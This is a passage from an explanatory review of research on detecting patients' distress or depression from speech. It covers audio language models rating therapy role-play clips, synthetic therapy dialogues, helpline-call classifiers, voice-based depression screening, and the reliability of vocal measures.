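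The best of the ten models came closer to the labels than the experts did, with a mean error of 0.720 and a correlation of 0.587. These figures cover all 1,802 turns, so the comparison is not exact. Still, if the labels were a good substitute for expert judgement, a small, freely available model would be unlikely to match them better than a panel of experts. It possibly did so because it rates speech in similar ways to GPT-audio, such as by treating the same words as signs of distress. A model could then score well partly by making the same errors as GPT-audio.

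The labels seem good enough for ranking the models. When the researchers ranked them on only the expert-rated clips, the order was similar to that on the full set (a correlation of 0.882), so the top models are probably better at the task than the bottom ones. This similarity is weaker evidence that sound helps, because adding sound changed most models' errors far less than the choice of model did.

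### What the ten models achieved

Hu and colleagues tested only models that a clinic could run on its own computers, because sending therapy recordings to a commercial service raises privacy problems. Each model rated every turn from the sound alone, the transcript alone, and both together. The models always had the text of the three previous turns. Except in the last column, the table gives the mean absolute error in points, so lower is better.

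| Model | Sound | Transcript | Both | Rank correlation, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B* | 0.824 | 0.746 | 0.720 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-Omni* | 0.785 | 0.873 | 0.813 | 0.583 |
| Ultravox-v0.5 | 0.912 | 0.883 | 0.895 | 0.513 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.931 | 0.464 |
| Kimi-Audio* | 1.062 | 1.133 | 0.987 | 0.339 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.129 | 1.089 | 1.079 | 0.503 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 1.106 | 1.115 | 1.104 | 0.372 |
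| Audio Flamingo 3* | 1.156 | 1.143 | 1.106 | 0.410 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 1.114 | 1.156 | 1.137 | 0.359 |
| SALMONN | 1.606 | 1.585 | 1.601 | 0.038 |

\* Significantly better with both inputs than with the transcript alone.

Adding sound to the transcript reduced the error in eight of the ten models, significantly in four. The gains were mostly small. For Gemma, a 2026 Google model and the best overall, the error fell by 0.026 points, which is equivalent to moving 47 of its 1,802 answers one point closer to the label. Sound alone was significantly better than the transcript in three models and significantly worse in three.

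Kimi-Audio's error fell the most, by 0.146 points, but its rank correlation also fell, from 0.387 to 0.339. The sound probably shifted its answers towards a more suitable part of the scale without helping it distinguish more distressed turns from less distressed ones. The result for Qwen3-Omni is more convincing, because its error fell and its correlation rose from 0.531 to 0.583. Audio Flamingo 3 also improved on both measures.

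The significance tests treat every turn as independent, although many turns come from the same role-play. They therefore understate the uncertainty, and some of the four significant gains might not replicate with new speakers.

Part of the gain may also come from transcription errors and the test setup rather than tone of voice. Whisper produced the transcripts, so a model with the recording could sometimes recover words that Whisper got wrong. Some models can't run without a sound file, so the researchers gave them one second of silence in the transcript-only test, which may have made their answers worse.

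### What a constant guess would score

A mean error of 0.720 is hard to judge without knowing the error of a program that always gives the same answer. Hu and colleagues don't make this comparison, but SALMONN's results allow a rough estimate of that program's error. With both inputs, SALMONN's weighted kappa was 0.002 (95% confidence interval −0.003 to 0.005). A kappa so close to zero, with such a narrow interval, suggests that SALMONN gave almost every clip the same number.

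If it did, its errors reveal roughly how the labels are distributed. Its mean error was 1.601, its root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) was 1.922, and 34.4% of its answers were within one point of the label. Only certain mixtures of labels fit all three figures. For example, if SALMONN always answered 1, the labels could be about 23% ones, 12% twos, 52% threes, 9% fours and 4% fives. A program that always answered 3 would then have a mean error of

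$$0.23 \times 2 + 0.12 \times 1 + 0.52 \times 0 + 0.09 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 2 = 0.75.$$

Other mixtures also fit, and SALMONN may have been repeating a different number. Across these possibilities, the best constant guess would have a mean error between about 0.71 and 0.98. Even with both inputs, six of the ten models had errors above this range, though Kimi-Audio's was only just above it. Gemma's error is near the bottom of the range, so on this measure Gemma may be much better than a constant guess or no better at all.

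Gemma's rank correlation of 0.587 is better evidence that it detects something, because a constant guess can't rank clips. Gemma was also within one point of the label on 90.0% of turns, compared with about 71% to 80% for always answering 3. The experts' 81.4% is only slightly above that range, although the clips they rated may have had a different mix of labels.

MiniCPM-o ranked the turns almost as well as Ultravox, but its mean error was larger than if every turn had been given the same score. Its scores probably fitted the scale badly. A clinic might be able to correct that by adjusting them, but adjustment would not fix a model that ranks the turns badly.

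### Did the labels favour sound?

Some of the benefit of sound could come from how the researchers made the labels. GPT-audio received the recording of the patient's turn without a transcript and was instructed to use the voice as evidence. If it mistook a hoarse voice for a tearful one, another model with the recording might make the same mistake and be scored as correct, but a model with only the transcript could not make that mistake.

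However, GPT-audio may have relied mostly on the words despite its instructions. Gemma's ratings were nearly as close to the labels with the transcript alone (0.746) as with both inputs (0.720), so the labels seem to reflect much of what is in the words. If GPT-audio underused the voice, the study could underestimate how much sound helps. A fairer test would compare ratings from all three inputs with human ratings on a much larger set of clips.

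### The patient who laughs and says "nine"

Hu and colleagues discuss seven clips in detail to show when sound helps. In the most striking one, a patient laughs as she gives an imagined car journey a SUDS rating of nine, but the label is 1. From the sound alone, Gemma and Qwen3-Omni answered 1 and Ultravox answered 2. From the transcript alone, they answered 3, 4 and 4. With both inputs, they answered 3, 3 and 4, so the word "nine" seems to have outweighed the laugh.

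The label is open to question. The clip is not from any of the eight videos that experts rated, although experts did review the researchers' interpretation of the seven cases. The transcript of the patient's turn also includes "That's a nine?", which sounds like the therapist checking the answer. If so, the software included some of the therapist's speech in the patient's turn, and GPT-audio described a mixture of two voices.

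Even if the label is right, it describes only how she sounds while discussing an imagined situation. Nobody asked how she felt at that moment, and a laugh can come from nerves as well as from ease. The therapist needs the rating of 9 to decide when to introduce this step of the exposure. Showing a 1 as well would add little, and could do harm if the therapist took it to mean her fear was mild.

In another of the seven clips, the patient does rate her current distress, saying near the end of an exposure exercise that her SUDS rating is down to about four. The therapist ends the exercise and asks how she feels, and she answers, "I feel proud." The clip is labeled 1, which means no distress at all. She may have felt distress that she didn't express, though she could also have relaxed once the exercise was over.

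All three models rated "I feel proud" a 3 from the sound alone. The wording of the prompt may be part of the reason. The models had to rate the patient's "emotional intensity", which can be high when someone feels proud, even though the five definitions describe distress.

The patients in CBT-Audio are acting, so their SUDS ratings are part of the performance. A person who says "nine" may have no fear of driving. Researchers can therefore use CBT-Audio to test whether software recognises expressed distress, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, but not whether it recognises felt distress.

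### Do the models use tone or mainly words?

Experiments outside therapy suggest that audio language models rely heavily on words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models with multiple-choice questions about a speaker's emotion. In some clips, actors spoke neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in an emotional voice. Other clips contained sarcasm, where the words and the voice conflict, or only wordless sounds such as laughter and sighs. Two of the models were also tested in CBT-Audio. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for these two and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest overall.

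| Clips and input | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Always choosing the most common emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, sound only | 34.0 | 29.3 | 34.9 | 16.9 |
| Neutral words, sound and transcript | 19.8 | 25.3 | 41.7 | 16.9 |
| Sarcasm, sound and transcript | 39.1 | 39.1 | 42.6 | 39.0 |
| Laughter, sighs and similar, sound only | 22.7 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 32.6 |

When the words were neutral, the models picked up some emotion from the voice, but they often answered "neutral" when the speaker sounded emotional. Adding a transcript made this worse for both Qwen models, although it contained only words they could already hear. On laughter and sighs, all three models did worse than a program that always chose the most common emotion. Getting one clip right, such as the laughing patient's, therefore doesn't show that a model can interpret laughter.

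The sarcasm results may understate what the models detected. The models often detected something unusual in a clip, but they labelled most of these clips as ridicule or frustration, regardless of the actual emotion.

Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, came close to testing how models handle an "I'm fine" said in a flat voice. They synthesised positive, neutral and negative sentences in emotional voices, and asked each model to name the emotion in the voice and the sentiment of the words separately. Some clips paired a sad voice with positive words, such as "I am fine". Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, which were also in CBT-Audio, got both answers right in only about 2% of these clips, and two other models got both right in none.

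Human listeners also found the synthetic voices difficult. In a check of 150 clips, the majority choice of three listeners matched the intended emotion 64.6% of the time, so some of the models' errors may be due to unclear clips. Unclear clips can't explain a success rate of 2%, especially as the voices imitated actors, whose emotions are often exaggerated and easier to recognise.

The models seem to pick up more of the tone than they use. Chen, Ho and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal values of three models at successive stages of processing. Classifiers using the sound encoder's output identified the emotion in the voice about 75% of the time. By the last stage of the language model, this had fallen to between 59% and 67%, while accuracy for the sentiment of the words had risen above 85%.

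Further training on the synthetic clips raised the share of all test clips in which the three models got both the voice and the words right from between 21% and 32% to 67% or 68%. On recordings from other sources, accuracy for the emotion in the voice rose only from 51.5% to 57.0% in one model and from 60.7% to 62.0% in another, and it fell from 51.6% to 48.1% in Kimi-Audio. A clinic that wanted a model to recognise tone would probably need to train it on speech like that of its own patients.

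In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) also used synthetic speech in which the words and the voice conflict. They compared the models with human listeners and with software that analyses only the sound, and likewise found that the models relied mostly on the meaning of the words.

The results of Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, bear directly on CBT-Audio's labels, because one of the models they tested was GPT-audio 1.5. Instead of creating conflicts between words and voice, they measured how far the two differed in existing recordings. They estimated valence (*v*), arousal (*a*) and dominance (*m*, how much in control the speaker seems) once from the words and once from the voice, and calculated the distance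 between the two estimates:

$$D = \sqrt{(v_{\text{words}} - v_{\text{voice}})^2 + (a_{\text{words}} - a_{\text{voice}})^2 + (m_{\text{words}} - m_{\text{voice}})^2}.$$

Jing and Laban converted this distance into a probability that the words and the voice conflicted. When GPT-audio had both the sound and the transcript, its odds of naming the wrong emotion rose by 15% to 25% for each standard deviation increase in that probability. This held for acted sentences, television dialogue and online opinion videos. The finding is not very robust, since the effect in television dialogue disappeared when they used different software to analyse the voice.

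Adding sound to the transcript helped GPT-audio with some kinds of speech and hurt it with others. With one of the two prompts, its accuracy rose from 81.4% to 90.7% on acted emotional sentences but fell from 60.6% to 54.0% on dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*. Jing and Laban think the model uses the voice but has trouble combining it with the words when the two conflict.

If that also applies to therapy talk, CBT-Audio's labels are least reliable for clips where the patient's words and voice don't match. Hu and colleagues report the clearest benefit from sound in those same clips, and a therapist would find a second opinion most useful there.

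### Therapy dialogues written by software

Real therapy recordings are scarce and private, so some researchers use software to write sessions instead. For *Thousand Voices of Trauma*, BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 3,000 dialogues, six for each of 500 invented patients. Each patient's dialogues cover successive parts of a session of prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients repeatedly describe the traumatic memory aloud.

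The researchers also used the dialogues to test how well language models estimate distress. Claude rated the emotional intensity of each dialogue from 1 to 10, and the researchers measured how closely eight other language models reproduced its ratings. The average correlation with Claude's ratings across each patient's six dialogues ranged from 0.61 for the weakest model to 0.80 for the best, Mistral Large.

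These correlations are much higher than the 0.587 in CBT-Audio, but the task was easier. Distress in the dialogues usually peaks while the patient is describing the memory and then falls. A model could therefore get a high correlation by recognising which part of the session it was reading, without using any information specific to the patient. Claude also wrote the dialogues it rated, and its ratings were not checked against human ratings of distress.

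Seven therapists reviewed two complete transcripts. All seven found the patients' accounts at least somewhat detailed, but three judged the sessions inappropriate and two saw no value in them.

A follow-up, *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025), compared the synthetic dialogues with transcripts of real prolonged exposure. The speakers alternated in much the same way, but real utterances averaged 69 words and synthetic ones 23. Real utterances also varied far more in length. Software tested only on the synthetic dialogues would encounter few of the long monologues that are common in this therapy.

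The follow-up also compared the real and synthetic dialogues on ten measures specific to the treatment, such as emotional engagement and emotional intensity. Seven had very small *p*-values, which BN, Mattioli and colleagues interpret as strong alignment with real therapy. But the tests looked for differences, so a small *p*-value means that the two sets differed. The change in SUDS ratings over the session did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.073), which the researchers treat as a possible weakness of the synthetic data. This result could mean that the two sets were similar on this measure, or that the sample was too small to detect a difference. Although the study describes 200 dialogues of each kind, the test statistics fit a comparison of only 50 of each.

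A manual review of the synthetic dialogues found problems that automatic measures had missed. In one dialogue, the therapist praises the patient's insight in the middle of an exposure, which sounds kind but interrupts the treatment. In another, the therapist uses the SUDS incorrectly.

Neither study can show whether software detects distress in a voice, because the synthetic dialogues are only text. For the comparison with real sessions, the researchers also removed pauses and laughter from the transcripts. Without the laugh, even a careful reader would have trouble telling how the patient meant "That's a nine."

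## What do helplines, clinical interviews and depression screening show?

Outside therapy, software can pick out people with symptoms of depression moderately well from a short recording. In the largest study described here, the software flagged about 71% of the people whose questionnaire answers suggested depression, and wrongly flagged about 27% of the others. A study of helpline calls reports much higher accuracy for distress itself, but parts of the study are hard to reconcile with each other. Most of this research compares different people, so it offers little evidence that software could follow one patient's distress during a session.

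### Why the recordings come from elsewhere

Therapy recordings are private, and researchers usually need consent from both the patient and the therapist. Other speech is easier to get, because many helplines already record their calls, and volunteers can record an answer to a question on their phones and fill in a questionnaire within minutes.

Each setting resembles therapy in some ways. Helpline callers speak freely and are often in acute distress, but the counsellor may never have heard them before, and the telephone line removes part of the sound. In clinical interviews, everyone gets similar questions, which makes people easier to compare, but researchers usually have only one depression score for the whole conversation, so they can't check whether the software detects a change halfway through. A screening recording may be a single answer recorded with nobody listening. Such recordings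 can help show whether depressed people sound different on average, but not how a patient sounds when a therapist raises a painful subject.

### Distress in helpline calls

The helpline study comes closest to testing a distress estimate. In *Using Vocal Characteristics To Classify Psychological Distress in Adult Helpline Callers*, Iyer, Nedeljkovic and Meyer (2022) analysed 120 calls, 87 from women and 33 from men. They drew the calls at random from a pool of calls from an Australian suicide call-back service and police emergency calls.

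Six psychologists chose short stretches of the callers' speech to cover a range of distress levels and rated each one on the distress thermometer. This scale was developed for cancer patients and runs from 0 (no distress) to 10 (extreme distress). A rating of about 4 suggests that someone needs follow-up, so the researchers used that point to divide the 1,177 stretches into 754 with low distress and 423 with high distress.

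Nobody asked the callers how they felt, because the counsellors often had more urgent concerns. The software therefore learned to estimate the distress that callers expressed. Iyer and colleagues cite a palliative care study in which clinicians' ratings on the same scale agreed fairly well with 364 patients' own ratings (a concordance of 0.79, where 1 is perfect). But those clinicians probably knew more about their patients than a psychologist can learn from part of a phone call.

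When more than one psychologist rated the same call, they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92, compared with about 0.44 for the experts in Hu and colleagues' CBT study. The psychologists chose which stretches to rate and may have favoured clear examples, which could explain the difference. Software in a therapy session would also have to score unclear stretches.

The researchers cut the speech into frames of 40 milliseconds and gave every frame the rating of the stretch it came from. They started with 24 vocal characteristics, dropped those that largely duplicated others, and used a regression to choose seven of the remaining 19:

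- the strength of the sound
- the first formant, a resonance that depends on how the mouth shapes a vowel
- entropy, which is higher when the sound is more like noise
- the noise-to-harmonics ratio
- the median frequency, with half of the sound's energy above it and half below
- spectral slope, which describes how energy changes from low to high frequencies and which the researchers treat as a sign of breathiness
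- the depth of subharmonics, which they treat as a sign of roughness.

Average f0, the most consistent vocal sign of stress in the laboratory, is missing from the list. Iyer and colleagues say they couldn't measure it within the frequency range of telephone calls.

They then sorted the frames into two clusters with similar values and trained a classifier by component-wise gradient boosting. This method builds a prediction in many small steps. At each step, it tries every predictor separately and adds a little of the one that most reduces the remaining error:

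$$f_m = f_{m-1} + \nu\,h_m.$$

Here *f* is the prediction after *m* steps, *h* is the contribution of the chosen predictor and *ν* is a small number, such as 0.1. The total reduction in error from each predictor shows how much the model depended on it.

The classifier correctly labelled 382 of the 423 high-distress stretches (a sensitivity of 90.3%) and 728 of the 754 low-distress ones (a specificity of 96.6%). For single frames, the AUC was 0.97. Many of the mistakes involved callers who were very anxious but whispered or spoke softly, a kind of distress that therapists also need to notice.

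Iyer and colleagues tested the classifier on each caller after training it on the other 119, so no caller's speech was in both the training and the test data. However, they had used all 120 callers to choose the seven characteristics, so each test caller had already influenced the model's design. This alone probably wouldn't raise the measured accuracy by much.

The source of the model's accuracy is a bigger puzzle. Differences among individual callers accounted for 68% of the reduction in error, and the model captured these with a separate adjustment for each caller. It can't have learned adjustments for the new callers in the test, so its most important predictor should have been of no use there. Iyer and colleagues don't explain why the model did so well without it.

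Adding the clusters raised the classifier's accuracy from 75%, only 11 percentage points better than always choosing the more common label, to 94%. Yet the clusters were calculated from the same seven characteristics, so they added no new information about the voice. The article also swaps the numbers of high- and low-distress frames between passages. Until somebody repeats the study with new callers, 75% may be a better guide to the classifier's accuracy than 94%.

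The study found that more distressed men spoke louder, while more distressed women had breathier, noisier voices. Software trained mostly on one sex might therefore do worse on the other.

### Interviews with a virtual character

A third of the 105 studies reviewed in *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) used the same set of interviews, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus–Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ). It contains 189 interviews in which volunteers talk to Ellie, an animated character on a screen. Ellie seems to act by itself but is controlled by a hidden person, a setup known as a "Wizard of Oz" experiment.

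The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus (DAIC-WOZ) has no ratings of how distressed people were as they spoke. Its usual label comes from the Patient Health Questionnaire-8 (PHQ-8), which asks about symptoms of depression, and the volunteers had no formal diagnostic assessment. About 38% of the women and 22% of the men scored as depressed, so software could do slightly better than chance just by recognising a woman's voice.

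Early researchers hoped to find a vocal quality that distressed people share. One group measured vowel space, or how distinct a speaker's vowels are from one another, in recordings that included interviews from the larger collection behind DAIC-WOZ. Depressed speakers had a smaller vowel space on average, but only by 0.43 standard deviations, according to Iyer and colleagues. If the measurements follow bell curves, a randomly chosen depressed speaker would have a smaller vowel space than a randomly chosen non-depressed one about 62% of the time.

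Some studies measured whether the voice was breathy or tense. In a tense voice, the vocal folds close quickly and firmly, while in a breathy one they close gradually and let air escape. The normalized amplitude quotient measures this difference, with higher values for breathier voices. Marie, Machart and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment*, describe an early study of 16 people in which the quotient averaged 0.12 in those at risk of suicide and 0.09 in the others. A later study of 246 people also found breathier voices in adolescents at risk. But in a study of 20 patients, men at high risk sounded more agitated and women at high risk less expressive, so a breathy voice isn't a general sign of risk.

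### Suicide risk

Marie, Machart and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of voice and suicide risk, half of which had 67 participants or fewer. They report consistent differences between people at risk and others, especially in jitter and f0, but the direction varies between studies. When people held the vowel "ah", jitter was higher in the at-risk group in one study (0.83, against 0.42) and lower in another (0.63, against 0.73). Average f0 was 22 Hz lower in the at-risk group in one study and 70 Hz higher in another. A 70 Hz gap is closer to the difference between men's and women's voices than to an effect of mood, so the two groups in that study may have differed in sex or age.

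In most studies that report an AUC for the voice alone, the best result was between 0.62 and 0.78. The two exceptions both come from Iyer and colleagues. The AUC of 0.97 is from the helpline study, which classified distress rather than suicide risk. The AUC of 0.985 is from a study of 281 calls, which also reports an accuracy of 99.85%. For that study, the researchers chose police emergency calls to represent imminent risk. If the recording equipment made those calls sound different, the software could have scored well by detecting the phone system.

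Software does much worse at distinguishing suicidal patients from patients who are depressed but not suicidal, with an accuracy of around 60% in some studies. Clinicians need help with that distinction because many of their patients are already depressed. In the study of 20 patients, accuracy rose from 66% with speech alone to 94% when the software also received facts that a clinician can ask about directly, such as past suicide attempts and access to firearms.

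The quality of the research is another concern. *Detection of Suicide Risk Using Vocal Characteristics*, an earlier review by two of the helpline researchers, rated the risk of bias as high in 12 of its 21 studies and moderate in the other nine.

*Speech Emotion Recognition in Mental Health* (Jordan, Terrisse and colleagues, 2025) is more positive about a partly different set of 14 studies. Eight concerned depression or other mood disorders, three suicide risk and three psychotic disorders. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as low in most respects, but high for patient selection in five studies. Three of the five had no comparison group, and the other two did not use a representative sample.

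Despite the review's title, most of the 14 studies never identified an emotion. They predicted a diagnosis directly from measurements of the sound, so they don't test whether recognising emotions helps clinicians. The accuracy figures that Jordan and colleagues present as strong progress in depression research, 69% in 2013 and 98% in 2023, come from different tasks. The 2013 study graded severity among patients who all had depression, while the 2023 study separated depressed from non-depressed volunteers in DAIC-WOZ. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) found that depression software commonly relies on recognising speakers who appear in both the training and the test data, which can also produce high scores.

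### Screening for depression

The study with 71% sensitivity, *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025), tested software from Kintsugi, a San Francisco company. The researchers recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media. Participants used their own devices to answer the question "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds, and filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-item version of the depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more counted as moderate to severe depression. The researchers trained the software on 10,442 people and evaluated it on another 4,456.

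The software did not classify 920 of the 4,456 participants and recommended further evaluation instead. Among the rest, its sensitivity was 71.3% and its specificity 73.5%. It classified about 58% of all 4,456 correctly. It missed a larger share of depressed men than of depressed women (sensitivity was 59.3% for men and 74.0% for women), perhaps partly because men made up only 27% of the training group.

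The study's size is a strength, and its result is more believable than many higher ones because the software was evaluated on people who weren't used to train it. But three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and owned equity in it. Depression was also unusually common among the participants. Just over 45% scored as depressed, while Mazur and colleagues cite a US rate of 8.6% for major depressive episodes. If 86 people in a group of 1,000 were depressed and the software classified everyone, it would correctly flag about 61 of them and wrongly flag about 242 others, so only one alert in five would be right.

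The PHQ-9 is itself imperfect. Mazur and colleagues cite a sensitivity and specificity of 88% for it. Suppose the software's verdict depends only on the questionnaire result, so that it has no other information about who is really depressed. Its sensitivity for actual depression would then be

$$0.88 \times 0.713 + 0.12 \times (1 - 0.735) \approx 0.66,$$

and the same calculation gives a specificity of about 0.68. These figures are close to those in Shin, Cho and colleagues (2021), *Detection of Minor and Major Depression through Voice as a Biomarker*, which used recordings of clinical interviews with 93 people.

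Pooled results from many studies look better. Researchers often test several models in one study, so Maran and colleagues calculated two averages across studies, one from each study's best results and the other from its worst. *AI-driven speech biomarkers for disease diagnosis and monitoring* (2025) pools 11 studies of psychiatric disorders in general.

| Evidence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reference standard |
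|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur and colleagues, 3,536 people with a verdict | 71% | 74% | PHQ-9 score of 10 or more |
| Shin and colleagues, 93 people | 66% | 66% | Minor or major depressive episode |
| Maran and colleagues, best results | 84% | 83% | Mostly questionnaires |
| Maran and colleagues, worst results | 63% | 60% | Mostly questionnaires |
| *AI-driven speech biomarkers for disease diagnosis and monitoring* | 80% | 77% | Varied |

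The best results in Maran and colleagues' review are probably too optimistic, because the best of several models is usually ahead partly by luck, and the worst are too pessimistic, because nobody would use the weakest model. The highest accuracy reported in each study ranged from 29% to 99%, so a pooled average is a poor forecast for any particular clinic. Almost half of the studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect.

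The meta-analysis *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment* (Cantor-Cutiva, Carrillo-González and colleagues, 2026) found only six studies with enough data on average pitch (f0), and did not calculate sensitivity or specificity. Depressed people's voices were 1.82 Hz lower, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.56). The 95% confidence interval implied by these figures runs from about 8 Hz lower to 4 Hz higher. Average pitch alone is therefore not much use for detecting depression, and software that does better must be using other information.

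### A disorder that lasts weeks and distress that lasts minutes

Even a perfect depression test would not measure how distressed a person is during a recording. The PHQ-9 measures how often someone has had each symptom over the past two weeks, as *Diagnostic utility of a one-item question to screen for depressive disorders* describes, and several of the symptoms need not be upsetting at the time of the recording. A person who has trouble with sleep, energy, appetite and concentration nearly every day scores 12, above the usual threshold, but may still be calm while talking about their day.

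The label also affects what the software learns. If a patient scores 14 on the questionnaire, every part of her recording gets the same label, whether she is crying or telling a joke. Training therefore favours vocal features that stay the same throughout and treats changes from one turn to the next as noise.

A simple model shows how far apart the two tasks are. Suppose a vocal feature has a stable part, which differs from person to person, and a momentary part, which changes with every turn. If their variances are $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_m^2$, the stable part's share of the variance in an average of *k* turns is

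$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_m^2/k}.$$

If the stable part and the part that changes from turn to turn have equal variances, the stable part accounts for half of the variation in a single turn but 96% of the variation in an average of 25 turns. Averaging is good for screening because a single laugh or sob hardly affects the result, but a therapist watching a live display would want to see those moments.

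Tracking a patient from week to week falls between these two tasks, and some evidence suggests that speech can help with it. Jordan and colleagues describe a study that followed patients with major depression for 21 weeks. As a patient's depression eased, the pauses between the interviewer's speech and the patient's became shorter and less variable. Pauses accounted for 32% of the variation in patients' depression scores over time. Clips like those in Hu and colleagues' CBT study leave out these pauses.

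Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues (2026) note in *The VOICE-DEP study protocol* that most research on voice and depression records people only once. They plan to record medical interviews with the same patients at repeated visits.

The helpline study's labels are suited to studying changes within a conversation, because the psychologists rated separate stretches of each call. But the model's heavy dependence on differences among callers suggests that it learned more about which callers were distressed than about when they were distressed. Iyer and colleagues also describe an earlier study of follow-up appointments with 16 head and neck cancer patients. The patients' average f0 was higher when they expressed distress, openly or by implication, than when they spoke neutrally. The 95% confidence interval for the rise was about 2 to 24 Hz. If a patient's pitch typically varies by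 20 Hz from turn to turn, a 2 Hz rise would be undetectable in a single turn, and even a 24 Hz rise would not be unusual.

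## Are the scores reliable, and do they measure distress?

Some voice measurements are highly reliable but don't necessarily measure distress. A person's average pitch, for example, changes little from one recording to the next, so it is better for telling people apart than for judging how they feel. When researchers tested four simple vocal features, each speaker's averages were very consistent but had almost no relation to symptoms of depression or trauma.

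Reliability has to be checked separately for the people who provide the reference labels, for the vocal measurement, and for changes in one patient, because a tool can do well on one and badly on another.

### Agreement among raters

Listeners can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with one another. In *Reproducibility of the Cepstral Spectral Index of Dysphonia in Tracheoesophageal Speech*, raters judged the speech of people who had lost their larynx. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.74 between repeated ratings by the same person but only 0.25 between raters. Rating distress is a different task, but this result shows why ratings from one careful listener are not enough.

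Averaging the ratings of several people helps. If one rater has a reliability of *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

For three raters with an *r* of 0.25, this gives 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.50, the figure the study reports for averaged ratings. By the same formula, the averaged ratings of the five experts in CBT-Audio, whose pairwise agreement was about 0.44, would have a reliability of about 0.8. But averaging can't correct a mistake that all the raters share, so a reliable score can still be wrong, for example if all five experts take a tired patient for a sad one.

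### Repeating the measurement

To test a vocal measurement, researchers record the same people again when their condition should not have changed, for instance on consecutive days, as *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (2024) suggests. They often summarise the results with another form of the ICC:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{variance within people}}.$$

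Suppose the usual pitch of a group of women has a standard deviation of 20 Hz, and repeated recordings of the same woman have a standard deviation of 5 Hz. The ICC is 400 / (400 + 25), or 0.94. If the standard deviation between women were also 5 Hz, equally precise recordings would give an ICC of only 0.50. A high ICC can therefore result from large differences between people, and it doesn't show that the software can detect a small change in one of them.

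Many standard speech features repeat poorly even by this measure. *Repeatability of Commonly Used Speech and Language Features for Clinical Applications* tested features from free software on healthy people and on patients with two neurological diseases. The median ICC ranged from 0.02 to 0.55, depending on the task.

Reliability varies widely among speech features. In *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics in cognitively unimpaired adults*, ICCs ranged from −0.06 to 0.97, and fundamental frequency was the only feature to reach 0.75 from a single speech sample. Jitter needed two or three samples, depending on the task. Even with two samples, pause duration stayed below 0.50 when people kept an audio journal or described the same picture repeatedly. This is discouraging for estimating distress, because pauses are among the more promising signs of a patient's state.

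Reliability also depends on the setting. *Validating Biobehavioral Technologies for Use in Clinical Psychiatry* reports ICCs above 0.80 for most vocal features in interviews, but uniformly low ICCs in recordings from daily life. Therapy sessions are more like interviews than recordings from daily life, but the topic can change completely from one week to the next.

A low ICC is also harder to interpret for distress than for a stable trait. If a patient's score differs between Monday and Thursday, the measurement may be poor, or her distress may have changed. To tell which, researchers would need a rating of her distress with each recording, or recordings so close together that her distress had little time to change.

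### How unreliability weakens a correlation

Random error in either of two measures makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is. The usual formula for this effect, called attenuation, is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of } x \times \text{reliability of } y}.$$

Suppose a vocal measure has a reliability of 0.95, patients' distress ratings have a reliability of 0.60, and the true correlation between voice and distress is 0.40. The researchers would observe a correlation of about

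$$0.40 \times \sqrt{0.95 \times 0.60} \approx 0.30.$$

A weak correlation may therefore be partly due to the questionnaire's unreliability. But if a measure has nothing to do with distress, the formula makes no difference, because a true correlation of 0 stays at 0 however reliable the two measures are.

### Reliable scores, unreliable changes

A measure can be reliable at every session and still be bad at showing change. Suppose its reliability is 0.95, and patients' scores at two sessions correlate at 0.90. If the scores vary equally at both sessions, and their errors are unrelated, the reliability of the change from one session to the next is

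$$\frac{0.95 - 0.90}{1 - 0.90} = 0.50.$$

Suppose the scores have a variance of 100 at each session, of which 5 is error. Subtracting one session's scores from the other's cancels most of what is stable about each patient, so the differences have a variance of only 20. The two errors don't cancel, so they contribute 10 of that 20.

The reliability is low partly because most of these patients changed little. One whose distress had changed greatly could still stand out, so a therapist also needs to know how large a change must be before it is unlikely to be error. A common threshold is

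$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - \text{reliability}},$$

where SD is the standard deviation of scores among patients. If nothing has really changed, measurement error alone will exceed this threshold only about 5% of the time. For distress estimates with a standard deviation of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.95, the threshold is 0.50 points, so a drop from 3.4 to 2.9 would only just reach it. With a reliability of 0.80, the estimate would have to fall by a full point.

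### Stable voices and changing symptoms

Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) tested both reliability and validity in *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity*. They measured four features of each spoken word: average pitch (f0), pitch range, loudness, and duration adjusted for the number of syllables. They used four collections of English speech, only two of which included symptom ratings.

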